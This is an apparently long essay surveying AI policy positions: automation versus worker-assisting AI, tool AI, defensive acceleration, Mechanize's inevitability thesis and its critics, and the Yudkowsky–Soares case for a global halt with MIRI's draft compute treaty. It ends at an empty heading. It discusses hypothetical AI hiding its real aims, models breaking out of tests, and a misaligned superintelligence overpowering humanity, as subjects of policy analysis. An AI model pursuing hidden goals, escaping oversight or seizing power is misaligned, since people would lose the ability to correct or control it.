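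Acemoglu and Restrepo distinguish two effects of technology on workers: displacement, when machines take over tasks that people used to do, and reinstatement, when technology creates new tasks that people do better than machines. For example, a spreadsheet displaces a clerk who adds up columns but also creates work for analysts who compare hundreds of possible budgets. In the United States the two effects roughly balanced from 1947 to 1987, and workers' share of national income held steady. Afterwards displacement sped up, reinstatement slowed down and the share fell. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automation accounts for 50% to 70% of the rise in wage inequality over the later period.

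In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that machines would soon leave most people with little work to do. Instead, over the next forty years, workers' share of income in rich countries was the highest and steadiest on record, at about 70%. Governments had made full employment a central aim, partly because of Keynes's theory, and unions were at the height of their power. Siddarth and colleagues take this period as evidence that automation need not hurt workers. The evidence is suggestive, but it comes from a single period that was unusual in many other ways, and they list weaker regulation and the rise of dominant companies among the causes of the later decline in workers' share.

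Siddarth and colleagues have an explanation for why productivity growth halved even though the later machines replaced so many people. A machine that is about as good as a person can take the person's job while saving little. Suppose a call center pays a worker $20 an hour and a program can do the job equally well for $19. The company switches and saves a dollar an hour, and the worker loses a job. A program that is much worse than a person replaces nobody, though it may still help. In tasks where machines are already far ahead, any improvement is almost pure gain. They therefore think imitating people is the least rewarding goal for research. They prefer projects like AlphaFold, which worked on a problem where computers already did better than people and gave medical researchers a new tool.

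Taxes can lead companies to automate jobs that people do at lower cost. If a worker costs $50,000 a year and a program does the same job for $55,000, an employer who pays no tax on either keeps the worker. With a 20% tax on wages and none on software, the worker costs $60,000 and the employer buys the program. The firm saves $5,000, even though the job now uses $5,000 more in resources. Siddarth and colleagues argue that existing tax and regulatory rules make machines artificially cheap compared with people. Acemoglu extends the case in *Power and Progress* (2023), written with the economist Simon Johnson. Their remedies include taxing labor and equipment more evenly, subsidizing technology that complements workers, and giving workers' organizations more say in how employers use it.

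Siddarth and colleagues have less faith in letting AI replace people and then sharing out the proceeds. They support progressive taxes and a safety net, but they don't find promises of a future basic income credible, since the people making them do little to share power while they build the systems. Once the systems exist, their owners would be rich enough to resist sharing the proceeds.

Assistance is harder to tell from replacement when a tool is as general as today's AI. Webb describes a software engineer whose colleagues respond to every difficult problem by asking, "Why don't you just give it to Claude?" The engineer does, and has an impressive solution within minutes. The AI assists him, but it also makes him feel interchangeable with anyone else who can type the question. A government that subsidised assistance and taxed replacement would struggle to classify this case.

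The writer Cory Doctorow uses a different test. Solove (2026), in *Cory Doctorow's The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*, explains that a "centaur" is someone assisted by technology, while a "reverse centaur" is someone who has to assist the machine. Doctorow thinks centaurs mostly chose where and when to use AI, whereas reverse centaurs had it imposed on them. On this view, who decides how to use the software matters more than the software itself, which favors stronger rights at work over subsidies for particular kinds of program.

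Part of the economic case is also weaker now than it was in 2021, when Siddarth and colleagues objected that the industry was pursuing automation even where machines seemed unlikely to outperform people soon. Some companies now have AI write nearly all their code. Where AI is much cheaper or better than a person, replacing the person is no longer a waste of resources. The worry about who gets the money and power remains, and it becomes more serious as AI improves.

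### Tool AI and defensive acceleration

Other supporters of steering classify AI by how much danger it poses. In August 2025 the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that studies emerging technologies, published two scenarios by Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers of how the world might look by 2035 if people built AI differently. The institute presents the scenarios as material for criticism rather than as predictions or endorsements. In the "tool AI" scenario, people get many of the benefits they expect from AGI by using powerful systems that assist them but have little freedom to act alone.

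Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who contributed to that scenario, gives a fuller definition in Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*. He looks at three properties: how independently a system acts, how wide a range of tasks it can handle, and how capable it is. A system with only one of them is fairly easy to manage. A bot that bids in auctions acts independently but can do little else, and AlphaGo beat the best humans at the board game Go but could play only that game. Systems with two of the properties are more useful and more dangerous. Aguirre would forbid superintelligence and any system that has all three in full, which is how he defines AGI. He compares the difference between tools and the systems he would forbid to that between a chainsaw and a pet tiger, and doesn't claim that every tool is safe.

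Aguirre also wants guarantees of control. People should keep making the important decisions, and wherever a system acts by itself, its makers should estimate the probability of a failure and justify that estimate, as engineers do in other fields where mistakes can kill. The strongest justification would be a mathematical proof, for example that a person can always switch the system off. Programmers can already write such proofs for short programs. Aguirre hopes that AI will help them write proofs for much larger ones, and admits that the plan is very ambitious.

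Aguirre accepts that giving up AGI would delay cures for diseases, a delay that Andreessen compares to murder. Aguirre answers that the risks of waiting and rushing are unequal. If people wait and AGI turns out to be safe, almost everyone still gets its benefits later, but a fatal mistake can't be undone. This argument is strong if the chance of disaster is substantial and the wait is short. It is much weaker for people who will die before the wait is over, and the phrase "almost everyone" makes them easy to overlook.

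A more practical difficulty is that developers have already moved beyond tools. Aguirre describes most current systems as leaving the key decisions to people, but frontier models now work as agents. Customers pay for that independence because it saves them from paying a person. A company that sells only tools would lose business to one that sells agents, unless a rule binds both. Aguirre would also keep AGI off limits until somebody can guarantee its safety, so his program includes a halt on the most capable systems, much like Lovely's.

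The institute's other scenario starts from defensive acceleration, or d/acc, a term that Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin introduced in 2023. Buterin shares the accelerationists' enthusiasm for technology but would be selective about what to speed up. He favors inventions that help people protect themselves more than they help attackers, such as better vaccines and software that is harder to break into. The "d" also stands for decentralised and democratic. In the scenario, many groups build these defenses from the bottom up, using technologies that make it easier to coordinate. The people the institute consulted for the scenario include Buterin, *How AI Fails Us* co-author Glen Weyl, and a representative of the vaccine company PopVax.

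Defensive acceleration offers a way to avoid Harris's choice between chaos and dystopia. It depends on defenses improving faster than attacks, so that society can spread AI widely and survive the misuse. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, but a new vaccine still has to go through trials, factories and clinics while the disease spreads.

### Who should hold the power

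These writers all dislike concentrated power, but they disagree about how much of it safety requires. Siddarth and colleagues think the concentration results from the industry's goal. If success means a machine that works without people, the most impressive company is the one that puts the most money into the machine and employs the fewest people. In their example, Microsoft invested $1 billion in a single year, through OpenAI, in the language model GPT-3, which about 150 employees developed. By their estimate, that is about as much money per employee as the Soviet Union's central planning agency directed in 1975.

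In *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, Naam (2026) makes the boldest case for spreading AI. He contrasts a "singleton", one supremely powerful AI built by the most trustworthy people, with a "plural" world in which nearly everyone has access to capable models and they keep each other in check. He expects accidents and crimes in the plural world, as with every technology since the printing press. But he fears tyranny more, because there is plenty of evidence for it from the past century, while the fear of runaway AI rests largely on thought experiments. He therefore puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to concentrate control.

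The thought experiments are no longer the only evidence, since models have broken out of tests and into real businesses, though none has run away in the sense Naam means. His historical argument also leaves out technologies that people chose not to spread. One reader of the essay asked him to imagine "a wonderful diversity" of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. A single all-powerful AI isn't the only alternative to his plural world, because Aguirre would forbid that system too.

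Aguirre would still limit what developers can release. Users can remove most of an open model's safety measures, he writes, so the public should not get the most dangerous models. He also doubts that open models do much to disperse power, given that Microsoft, Apple and Google dominate operating systems despite free alternatives. He proposes keeping dangerous systems under tight control while sharing what they produce. Governments could develop AI under democratic oversight, or buy shares in AI companies and pay the public a dividend. AI assistants would have a legal duty to put their users' interests first, much as lawyers must put their clients' interests first.

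That would spread the money better than the power. A citizen with a dividend depends on whoever controls the system to keep paying it, which is Siddarth and colleagues' objection to promises of redistribution. But with open models, everyone depends on every user's restraint. Which risk is worse depends mainly on how much damage one person could do with an open model and how quickly others could stop it. Wide access is probably the better choice when the danger is fraud, but Aguirre's limits look wiser for engineered diseases, at least until defenses catch up.

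### What each plan assumes about competitors

Each plan includes something that one country could do alone, and most also depend on how rivals behave.

| Plan | What one country can do alone | What it assumes about rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Harris's narrow path | Product liability, limits on AI companions, protection for whistleblowers | They would rather slow down together than win |
| Lovely's freeze | Build a mass movement and offer a deal | Their governments will accept the deal and keep to it |
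| Directing AI toward assisting workers | Change taxes, subsidies and rights at work | They won't undercut its firms by replacing workers |
| Tool AI | Fund secure chips and provably safe software | They also expect to lose control of AGI |
| Defensive acceleration | Develop vaccines and secure software | Their attacks won't outpace its defenses |
| Naam's plural world | Keep access to AI open | None of them will get far ahead |

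Acemoglu's program depends least on cooperation from other countries. If AI that assists workers is also more productive than AI that replaces them, a country gains by adopting it whatever its rivals do. But if replacing workers becomes much cheaper, the country's exporters will lose sales to foreign firms that automate. Siddarth and colleagues see a similar danger for poorer countries, which might cut labor protections in a "race to the bottom".

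Defensive acceleration doesn't need rivals to cooperate either, because a vaccine works whether or not they have signed an agreement. But it doesn't stop a rival from building a superintelligence, and nobody knows what a defense against one would look like. Naam's plan has a similar weakness. If AI begins to speed up its own development, the leader might pull so far ahead that the other models could no longer keep it in check, producing the singleton he fears.

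Aguirre tries to make a case for stopping that doesn't require governments to trust each other. He describes an AGI race between the United States and China as a contest over "which nation superintelligence gets first". A government that believed this would stop racing for its own sake, because winning would mean losing power to the machine. But a government that thinks its own engineers can keep control will see a rival's caution as a chance to take the lead.

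## The claim that competition has already settled the outcome

Every plan to steer AI faces the problem that a government may see a rival's caution as a chance to take the lead. People who hold the inevitability view think this problem has no solution. They argue that if one company or country refuses to build a profitable technology, another will build it, so refusing changes only who profits.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written* that physical limits and economic incentives have already fixed the course of civilization "to a first approximation", and that people will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever they choose. They compare humanity to a stream that reaches the valley floor whatever barriers people put in its way. Their company, Mechanize, exists to bring about "the full automation of the economy", and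 the essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs.

### From the order of inventions to the end of work

Barnett and colleagues start with the order in which inventions become possible. Nobody could build a telescope before someone had learned to grind lenses, or light a street with electricity before someone could generate it. That is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show that a telescope must follow once there are lenses. For that, they rely on cases where several people independently invented the same thing at about the same time, and on resemblances between societies that had no contact. They also give an example from AI. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

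People have left some possible technologies unused, but Barnett and colleagues conclude that attempts to prevent a technology fail when it offers a quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage. They think governments may manage to delay or regulate such a technology, but not to do without it. Nuclear power was easy to restrict, they argue, because coal, oil and gas do much the same job at a similar price. Nuclear weapons had no such substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to stop the spread. They admit that human cloning looks like a real counterexample, but say it would take many decades to give anyone an advantage.

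To show that AI that replaces workers has this kind of advantage over AI that assists them, Barnett and colleagues compare two ways to clean rooms. One is to give a cleaner better equipment, such as a vacuum or a robotic arm that picks up trash, and the other is to build a robot that cleans the whole room alone. Suppose a hotel chain has 3,000 rooms to clean each day and each cleaner can do 15, so it needs 200 cleaners. Better equipment might let each cleaner do 20, but the chain would still need 150 cleaners. With enough robots it would need none, and it could open another hotel without finding anyone to clean it. Barnett and colleagues think the same reasoning applies to virtually every job, so a country that held out against AI would quickly fall far behind.

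The example shows that robots would remove a limit on growth, but not that they would be cheaper than a cleaner with a good vacuum. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) finds that robots can perform three quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, though mostly in limited settings, and that they compete with people on cost for only 0.3% of job tasks. If prices fall as they have in the past, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. These figures don't refute Barnett and colleagues, who are talking about the long run, and better AI could make robots cheaper sooner. But the figures suggest that, for physical work, the long run could be decades away.

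The argument is stronger for work done on a computer. A company whose AI agent can do a bookkeeper's job can run a second copy for the price of the computing, with no robot to buy. Cleaning rooms is an odd example, because physical work is where replacing people takes longest to become profitable.

Barnett and colleagues finish by arguing that full automation is desirable as well as inevitable. They expect great abundance, cures that lengthen billions of lives, and perhaps an end to chronic pain. Their advice depends more on the claim that automation is desirable than on their earlier arguments, because someone who thought full automation was certain but harmful would want to delay it as long as possible.

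Barnett himself has given a reason to worry. Drago's *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the Mechanize essay, quotes an article from earlier in 2025 in which Barnett guessed that wages had a one in three chance of falling below subsistence, the minimum a person needs to stay alive, within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100 years. If AI can do every job and companies can keep adding more of it, while land and energy remain scarce, pay will tend to fall toward the cost of running the AI, because an employer who can get a day's work from a machine for $5 has no reason to pay a person $50 for it.

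Mechanize answers that people could live on government support, investments or charity. It points out that rich countries already redistribute income on a huge scale, although the wealthy would presumably prefer that they didn't. It also cites Qatar as a place where people live well without depending on their own labor. Drago replies that Qatar is unusual. In most oil states, rulers get their money without needing productive citizens and tend to neglect them. Qatar has far more oil and gas per citizen than most of these states, which explains part of the difference. But the rest comes from how each country is governed, so even Mechanize's own example suggests that the same source of wealth can lead to very different lives.

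### Why competition can defeat a choice

Allan Dafoe, who leads frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, developed a more careful version of the inevitability view when he was an academic. He explained it in a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He asked why history contains long, steady trends that nobody planned. For example, the number of components on a computer chip has grown at a predictable rate for decades, and after the Second World War the economies of Germany and Japan returned to their earlier growth paths within ten years.

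Some earlier scholars had explained such trends by treating technology almost as a being with its own aims. Social constructivists later studied how particular machines were developed and found only people with competing ideas, who could easily have designed the bicycle or the airplane differently. They concluded that technological determinism was a mistake.

Dafoe thinks both groups are partly right. A new technology lets people live differently without compelling them to, and many societies may ignore it. But if one society adopts it and becomes richer or stronger in war, its neighbors must copy it or risk losing territory, customers or independence. After enough rounds of this, the surviving societies resemble one another in whatever makes them competitive, even if none wanted to change. Technology opens the door, Dafoe says, and "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".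 He calls this theory military–economic adaptationism.

Competition can shape governments even when wars are rare. A government can imagine losing a war or a market and reform before that happens, much as aircraft designers test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of crashing planes. Historians who study a single decision may therefore see only an official with strong opinions about national greatness, and miss the pressure that made those opinions common.

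Dafoe compares competition to the Moon's effect on the sea. Wind and thrown stones explain ripples without reference to the Moon, but the Moon explains why the whole sea rises and falls. Likewise, choices can explain what a country does this decade, while competition explains what most countries end up doing over several centuries.

Japan is his main example. In Dafoe's account, its Tokugawa rulers brought the country's gunmakers together and paid them not to make guns, and Japan did without firearms for about 200 years, until outsiders were strong enough and interested enough to end that choice. In 1853, the American naval officer Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade, and promised to return with more ships. After some 15 years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could about Western industry.

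The sea protected Japan for longer than a country on the Asian steppe could have expected. AI developers have much less protection, since their rivals are often only months behind. Still, the Japanese case shows how much can happen before competition forces a change, since several generations lived their whole lives under a policy that was doomed in the long run.

Dafoe's theory also doesn't support the claim that full automation is desirable. Competition spreads whatever makes societies powerful, whether or not it is good for the people in them. Dafoe mentions farming, which probably left the typical person less healthy and worse off for thousands of years. Farming societies could still outcompete their neighbors, so the neighbors lost their way of life even though they preferred it.

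Competitive pressure exists only while rivals act separately. Dafoe says military competition has declined in the modern era, although fear of falling behind an adversary still influences governments. He thinks a world able to coordinate could limit its use of AI to what was safe, even if nobody had fully solved alignment. Humanity's ability to act together has changed over time, since there were almost no permanent international organisations two hundred years ago. Barnett and colleagues treat that ability as constant, which leaves little room for coordination in their argument. But those organisations took generations to build, and an agreement on AI might be needed within a few years. This objection therefore refutes inevitability in principle, but it helps in practice only if rivals can reach agreement through something close to the institutions they already have.

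Dafoe is more skeptical than Buterin and other supporters of defensive acceleration about choosing which technologies arrive first. That requires finding two paths that would both work and predicting which would turn out better. Anyone who knows what will work next could build a very good business on it, so somebody is probably pursuing it already. Even success may change little. For example, researchers worried about AI safety helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers and also made chatbots much more useful. Dafoe suggests that without those researchers, companies might have found an equivalent about two years later because their products needed it.

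Dafoe nevertheless considers safety research a good bet. Cars existed for decades before seatbelts became common, though someone could have invented the seatbelt first. He would concentrate on problems that companies have no commercial reason to solve in time, such as a future AI that hides its real aims. Outsiders who work on these problems could make a lasting difference, whereas work on a problem that market pressure will fix anyway brings the solution forward by a couple of years at most.

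### Testing the case against Mechanize

Drago named his essay after John Calvin, the Protestant reformer who taught that God decides before people are born who will be saved. Drago thinks people who believe technology is preordained can speed up something harmful without feeling responsible for it. He has his own business interest, since he co-founded Workshop Labs, which builds AI meant to serve individual users.

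Drago objects that Mechanize's thesis starts out covering technologies in general but narrows to those that give a decisive advantage once the essay turns to nuclear power and cloning. He is right. The narrower thesis is more plausible, but much of the essay's evidence no longer supports it. For instance, two people inventing the telephone at the same time doesn't show whether a government could have banned it.

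For the narrower thesis to apply to AI that replaces workers, that AI must also have no good substitute, and AI that assists workers is an obvious possible one. By Barnett and colleagues' own account of nuclear power, a technology is easy to restrict when an alternative works about as well and costs about the same. Whether the thesis applies therefore depends almost entirely on their comparison of the robot with the better-equipped cleaner.

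Drago also calls the position unfalsifiable, meaning that no evidence could count against it. Mechanize can call a technology inevitable if people develop it and say it wasn't decisive if they don't. This criticism is only partly fair. Barnett and colleagues exclude cloning because its benefits would take so long to arrive, and a person could judge that without knowing whether anyone had developed it. But they don't say how large or quick an advantage has to be to be decisive. They also say only that full automation will happen "eventually", so no year without it can prove them wrong.

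They could fix this by committing to numbers, such as the share of tasks that machines do more cheaply than people. If robots were still competitive for less than 1% of tasks in 2060, despite decades of investment, the forecast for physical work would look poor.

Drago also objects that people who are sure of an outcome shouldn't need to recruit for it. Karl Marx thought revolution was a law of history and still wrote a pamphlet calling for one. Calvin preached constantly to people whose fate he considered settled. Mechanize says full automation is coming regardless, yet advertises for engineers.

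This fails as a refutation. Barnett and colleagues say that people can choose whether to hasten automation, and hiring engineers is a way to hasten it. A builder who is certain that a city will get a new bridge can sensibly compete for the contract. The advertisement shows that Mechanize gains if engineers believe the essay, which is a good reason to check its reasoning but not evidence that it is wrong.

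If hiring more engineers can speed up automation, though, engineers who refuse the work can delay it. Drago argues that AI depends on an unusually small number of talented people, and mentions that Meta offered one researcher a billion dollars, was turned down, and reportedly had to add another $500 million. One person's refusal matters more in AI than in a field with thousands of equally good applicants, though it will matter less if companies automate AI research.

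Drago's most constructive reply is that AI built to assist people might compete with AI built to replace them. As companies automate jobs, he expects workers to pay for tools that keep them employable. Because there are many more workers than employers, the makers of those tools would have more customers and could improve their products faster. He compares this to solar power, which subsidies supported until it became cheap. He would also give people personal AI models trained on the unwritten knowledge they have gained from experience, so that they could profit from it.

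This could work for a time, perhaps a long time, but it doesn't answer the long-run argument, because a person assisted by a tool still has to sleep and be paid. Drago admits that his market would shrink if workers lost their incomes, which is why he wants to start now. Once a personal model has learned what makes an employee valuable, the employer might also prefer to use the model instead. Whether the employee then gets paid for the model's work or loses the job depends on who owns the model. Drago wants only the user to control it, but in a workplace that would probably take a law or a strong contract.

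Drago therefore shows that Mechanize hasn't proved its claim, but he doesn't show that the claim is false. Competition may well lead to AI that can do most jobs more cheaply than people, especially computer work, unless governments or companies agree to something else.

### What an inevitable technology leaves open

Even if someone will eventually build AI that can do every job, it may still matter who builds it, when, and under what rules. *Water Above the Ocean*, another reply to Mechanize, illustrates this with the independence of Britain's colonies, even though its author is a self-described technological determinist. Britain was too small to rule a distant empire forever, so independence was coming in any case. America won it quickly, while Canada and Australia received it slowly and peacefully. In India, independence displaced millions of people and hundreds of thousands died. All four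 became independent, but the way it happened clearly mattered.

The route to advanced AI could matter in similar ways. If an AI that can help design diseases arrives in five years instead of two, governments have three more years to prepare vaccines and screen orders for dangerous genetic material. If an elected government controls the most powerful systems, citizens have more ways to limit their use than under a dictator. And if machines do all the work, their owners collect the income, so it matters a great deal whether ownership is spread across the population or confined to a few families.

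Delay is valuable only if people use the extra time to prepare, and it loses whatever good the technology would have done in the meantime. *Water Above the Ocean* supports getting self-driving cars onto the road quickly because they could save millions of lives, and it counts the children who would die while waiting for other advances. But Barnett and colleagues need to weigh that loss against the value of preparing before they can recommend acceleration, even if the technology will come anyway.

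People who claim that competition has already settled the outcome could give a better answer, that competition determines which rules survive as well as which technologies do. If one country taxes AI heavily to support people who have lost their jobs, AI companies may move to another country that doesn't. Generous or cautious rules might then disappear for the same reason that Japan's ban on guns did.

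The strength of that pressure depends on how much a rule costs. A safety test that adds 1% to the price of a product is unlikely to decide which country becomes richer, but giving up the product might. Countries that trade with each other have kept very different taxes and welfare systems for decades. Mechanize relies on this when it cites existing redistribution as a reason to expect that people will share in the wealth, so it can't also hold that competition leaves governments no room to choose.

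The inevitability view is therefore a serious objection to one country permanently giving up a hugely profitable technology while its rivals go ahead. It is a much weaker objection to product liability, safety testing or higher taxes on the owners of AI, and it barely applies to a delay that all the main rivals accept. Barnett and colleagues concede most of this when they say that governments may be able to delay or regulate a technology even if they can't prevent it.

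The Mechanize essay also assumes that the technology benefits whoever adopts it. That assumption fails for a superintelligence that nobody could control, which is why Aguirre argues for stopping. Governments that didn't see the danger could race toward a result that all of them would hate. The essay doesn't discuss that possibility, which is the main reason to stop for people who hold the halt view.

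## The claim that anything short of a halt is too little

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think companies and governments are already racing toward a result they would all hate. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is the best-known statement of the halt view. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with superintelligence, and Soares is its president. In the book's online *Resources for Chapter 13*, they call a long global ban on advanced AI development "the only real path forward".

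### Why Yudkowsky and Soares expect disaster

Their argument begins with how companies make AI. Engineers write a program that adjusts billions of numbers inside a model, a little at a time, until the model gives good answers. Nobody picks the individual numbers, and nobody can read the model's goals from them. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) compares the process to growing a plant, which takes water, soil and sunlight but no knowledge of DNA.

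Training of this kind rewards behavior, but the drives behind that behavior may be strange. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it with evolution. Early humans who sought out energy-rich food were more likely to survive, but humans inherited a taste for sugar rather than a desire for calories. When people gained control over their food, they invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides no energy. Similarly, an AI that learned to win human approval might, once it had enough power, satisfy its own drives in a way that has little to do with human welfare. It wouldn't have to hate people to harm them, just as people clear orangutans' forests for the land even though most wish the animals well.

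Yudkowsky and Soares predict that a superintelligence would defeat humanity, though they don't claim to know how. They compare this to chess, where anyone can predict that the program Stockfish will beat a human player without predicting its moves.

*If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in The Argument, agrees that people couldn't contain a superintelligence with long-term goals, any more than five-year-olds can outwit a parent. But it finds two premises barely defended: that nobody can soon build a superintelligence that answers questions without having goals of its own, and that waiting for more warning signs makes no sense. A reviewer for Lawfare thinks the conclusion depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in taking over, and what happens before the first superhuman system exists.

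A 10% chance of extinction might be reason enough for a halt, so the case for one doesn't need the certainty of the book's title. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) identifies two claims that the case also needs, and that Yudkowsky and Soares argue much less fully than the danger: that a treaty is the best way to avert the catastrophe, and that governments must adopt it now.

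### What the treaty would ban

MIRI researchers have tried to fill that gap with a draft treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues presented it in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. The United States and China would lead a coalition, open to other countries, that would limit how much computation anyone may use to train a model.

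Researchers measure the computation used to train a model in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a chip performs. The treaty would not restrict training runs below 10²² FLOP, would require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and would ban anything larger. That upper limit was already low by 2025, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Its makers could not legally train it again under the treaty, but people could keep using existing models.

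A limit on computation wouldn't be enough by itself, because researchers keep finding ways to build equally capable AI with less of it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. Their treaty would let people keep up to 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, outside monitored buildings. To stay equally strict, that limit would have to fall to about five chips after one year, two after two years and less than one after three, so governments would eventually have to monitor home computers.

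Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban some research, including research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, more efficient AI chips, and ways to spread training across many small sites. Work on narrow uses such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars could continue. They call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but say they see no other way to keep the treaty from becoming useless.

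### How anyone would check

AI chips are much easier to find than software. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that TSMC depends on. Governments would track new chips from the factory, hunt for existing ones, and move every large group of them into registered data centers.

Inspectors would then have to find out what the chips are doing. The full 2025 version of *An International Agreement* lists cameras, measurements of power use, and rerunning a sample of the work to check whether the operator described it honestly. Training with 2025 methods required chips to exchange data much faster than running a finished model did, so inspectors could also require slow cables between chips. The owner could then keep serving a chatbot but could not train a new one.

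Research is harder to police because it can happen on a whiteboard. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to monitor it, and they estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible mechanisms, which is a useful start but doesn't show that they would catch a government determined to cheat.

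If a country or group tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, attack the facility. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a member that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice, during which the others could make sure it kept no means of building superintelligence. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) defends stating the threat of force openly. He argues that wars often start because one side fails to predict what the other will do, so a clear threat is less likely to be carried out than a vague one.

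Scher and colleagues openly acknowledge the treaty's drawbacks. The world would give up useful AI, the United States would lose its lead, inspections might expose secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. Some of the treaty's powers could also help an authoritarian government. The restrictions might last for decades, since they would end only when alignment researchers had a record of success over many years and broad agreement that their methods would work on a superintelligence.

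### Whether half a halt gives half the safety

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, somebody else would probably catch up within a couple of years. Yudkowsky argues that closing one coal plant makes the world slightly less warm, but shutting down 5% of AI research would only delay the deaths a superintelligence would cause, not prevent 5% of them.

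That is a good argument against a ban in one city, but a weaker one against milder measures in general. If nobody knows how long alignment will take, each extra year of work adds something to the chance of finishing in time. Scher and colleagues say that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, although it might not be enough. Partial measures can therefore reduce the risk somewhat if people use the time well.

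The halt view has a better argument about timing. Nobody can predict how much training will produce a dangerous model, so anyone who plans to stop just before that point could easily stop too late. Once such a model exists, governments have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains a new one. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) therefore urges governments to act now rather than wait for another warning shot.

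Scher and colleagues also doubt that the resilience gradualists recommend would be enough. Some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, may always take fewer resources than defending against them. Even where defenders would win in the end, attackers might get the tools first. For example, somebody might have a model that can break into power grids and hospital networks before all of them have been secured.

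### The appeal of the middle

People who think AI could kill everyone disagree bitterly about how much to ask for. The reviewer for The Argument compares the two sides to progressive and centrist Democrats. The centrist side wants to study AI as it becomes more powerful, and says it will support strict rules if the evidence justifies them. Yudkowsky thinks these people are imitating their idea of a sensible person instead of responding in proportion to the danger. If a plane has a 50% chance of crashing on takeoff, the airline should ground it first and study it afterwards, and nobody would defend letting it fly with half the passengers as a compromise.

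The midpoint of a debate is also poor evidence because it depends on who is arguing. If a new movement demanded the destruction of every computer, the midpoint would shift toward stricter rules, but the danger from AI would not change.

Masley (2026), in *Thinking about the future of AI shouldn’t feel like choosing options*, describes feeling the temptation himself. He is cheerful, likes markets and technology, and is drawn to the view that AI will make the world very strange without endangering anyone's survival. When he asks himself why, he finds that he has been choosing beliefs as if from a buffet, based on what they would show about his taste. Worrying about catastrophe doesn't suit the person he wants to be. He writes that the same impulse would have led him to play down both World Wars before they began.

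Masley was a teacher when COVID-19 arrived, and about a week and a half before his school closed he began telling students to take their belongings home every day. Most of his colleagues were still laughing at the idea. But when someone anonymously threatened to shoot people at the school, he went to work as usual, because such threats are nearly always false and his drive there was more dangerous. In both cases he based his response on how likely the danger was.

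This objection applies to anyone who holds the middle position because it sounds mature, but not to Narayanan and Kapoor, who give reasons for expecting slow change, or to Harris, who considers the present course insane. Extreme views can also be flattering, since a person may enjoy feeling that only they are brave enough to see the end coming or clever enough to dismiss the danger.

A related mistake is to choose a policy because it will easily persuade people. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares recalls dinners at which people worried about AI brought up terrorists using chatbots, and an elected official replied that he was more afraid of a superintelligence that could wipe out humanity. Soares thinks the softer message seems dishonest and leads to policies for the wrong problem.

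### An illustrative calculation

A simple example with invented numbers lets us compare policies by their risks instead of by who sounds reasonable. Suppose a catastrophe would do 100 units of harm. Apart from any catastrophe, doing nothing does 0 units of harm, moderate rules do 2 and a halt does 10. Nobody knows whether the world is "mild", meaning AI is fairly easy to keep safe, or "severe", meaning it is hard. The expected harm of each policy is its own harm plus 100 times the risk of catastrophe that remains under it.

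| Policy | Risk in the mild world | Expected cost | Risk in the severe world | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5% | 5 | 50% | 50 |
| Moderate rules | 1% | 3 | 45% | 47 |
| Halt | 1% | 11 | 5% | 15 |

Moderate rules are best in the mild world and a halt is best in the severe one. If *p* is the probability that the world is severe, moderate rules have an expected loss of 3 + 44*p* and a halt has one of 11 + 4*p*. Doing nothing is never the best option, whatever the value of *p*. Moderate rules and a halt have the same expected loss, 11.8, when *p* is 20%. Above 20%, the halt's is lower, so someone who thinks the world is probably mild can still have good reason to support a halt.

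Now suppose moderate rules cut the risk in the severe world to 10% instead of 45%. Their expected loss there falls from 47 to 12, below the halt's 15. Their expected loss was already lower in the mild world, so they are now the better choice however likely the severe world is.

Two people can agree about how dangerous AI might be and still disagree about a halt, because they disagree about whether moderate rules would work when the danger is great. Gradualists tend to think that monitoring, limits on access and automatic shut-offs would work even then. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, including auditors and regulators.

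The result also depends on how bad a catastrophe is. If it is a loss of 1,000 units, a halt becomes the better choice once the severe world is more than 2% likely, or more than 16% likely if the alternative is the more effective moderate rules. People who hold the halt view would say that human extinction is far more than ten times as bad as a halt, so they have reason to prefer the larger figure of 1,000.

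### What defenders of milder measures can say

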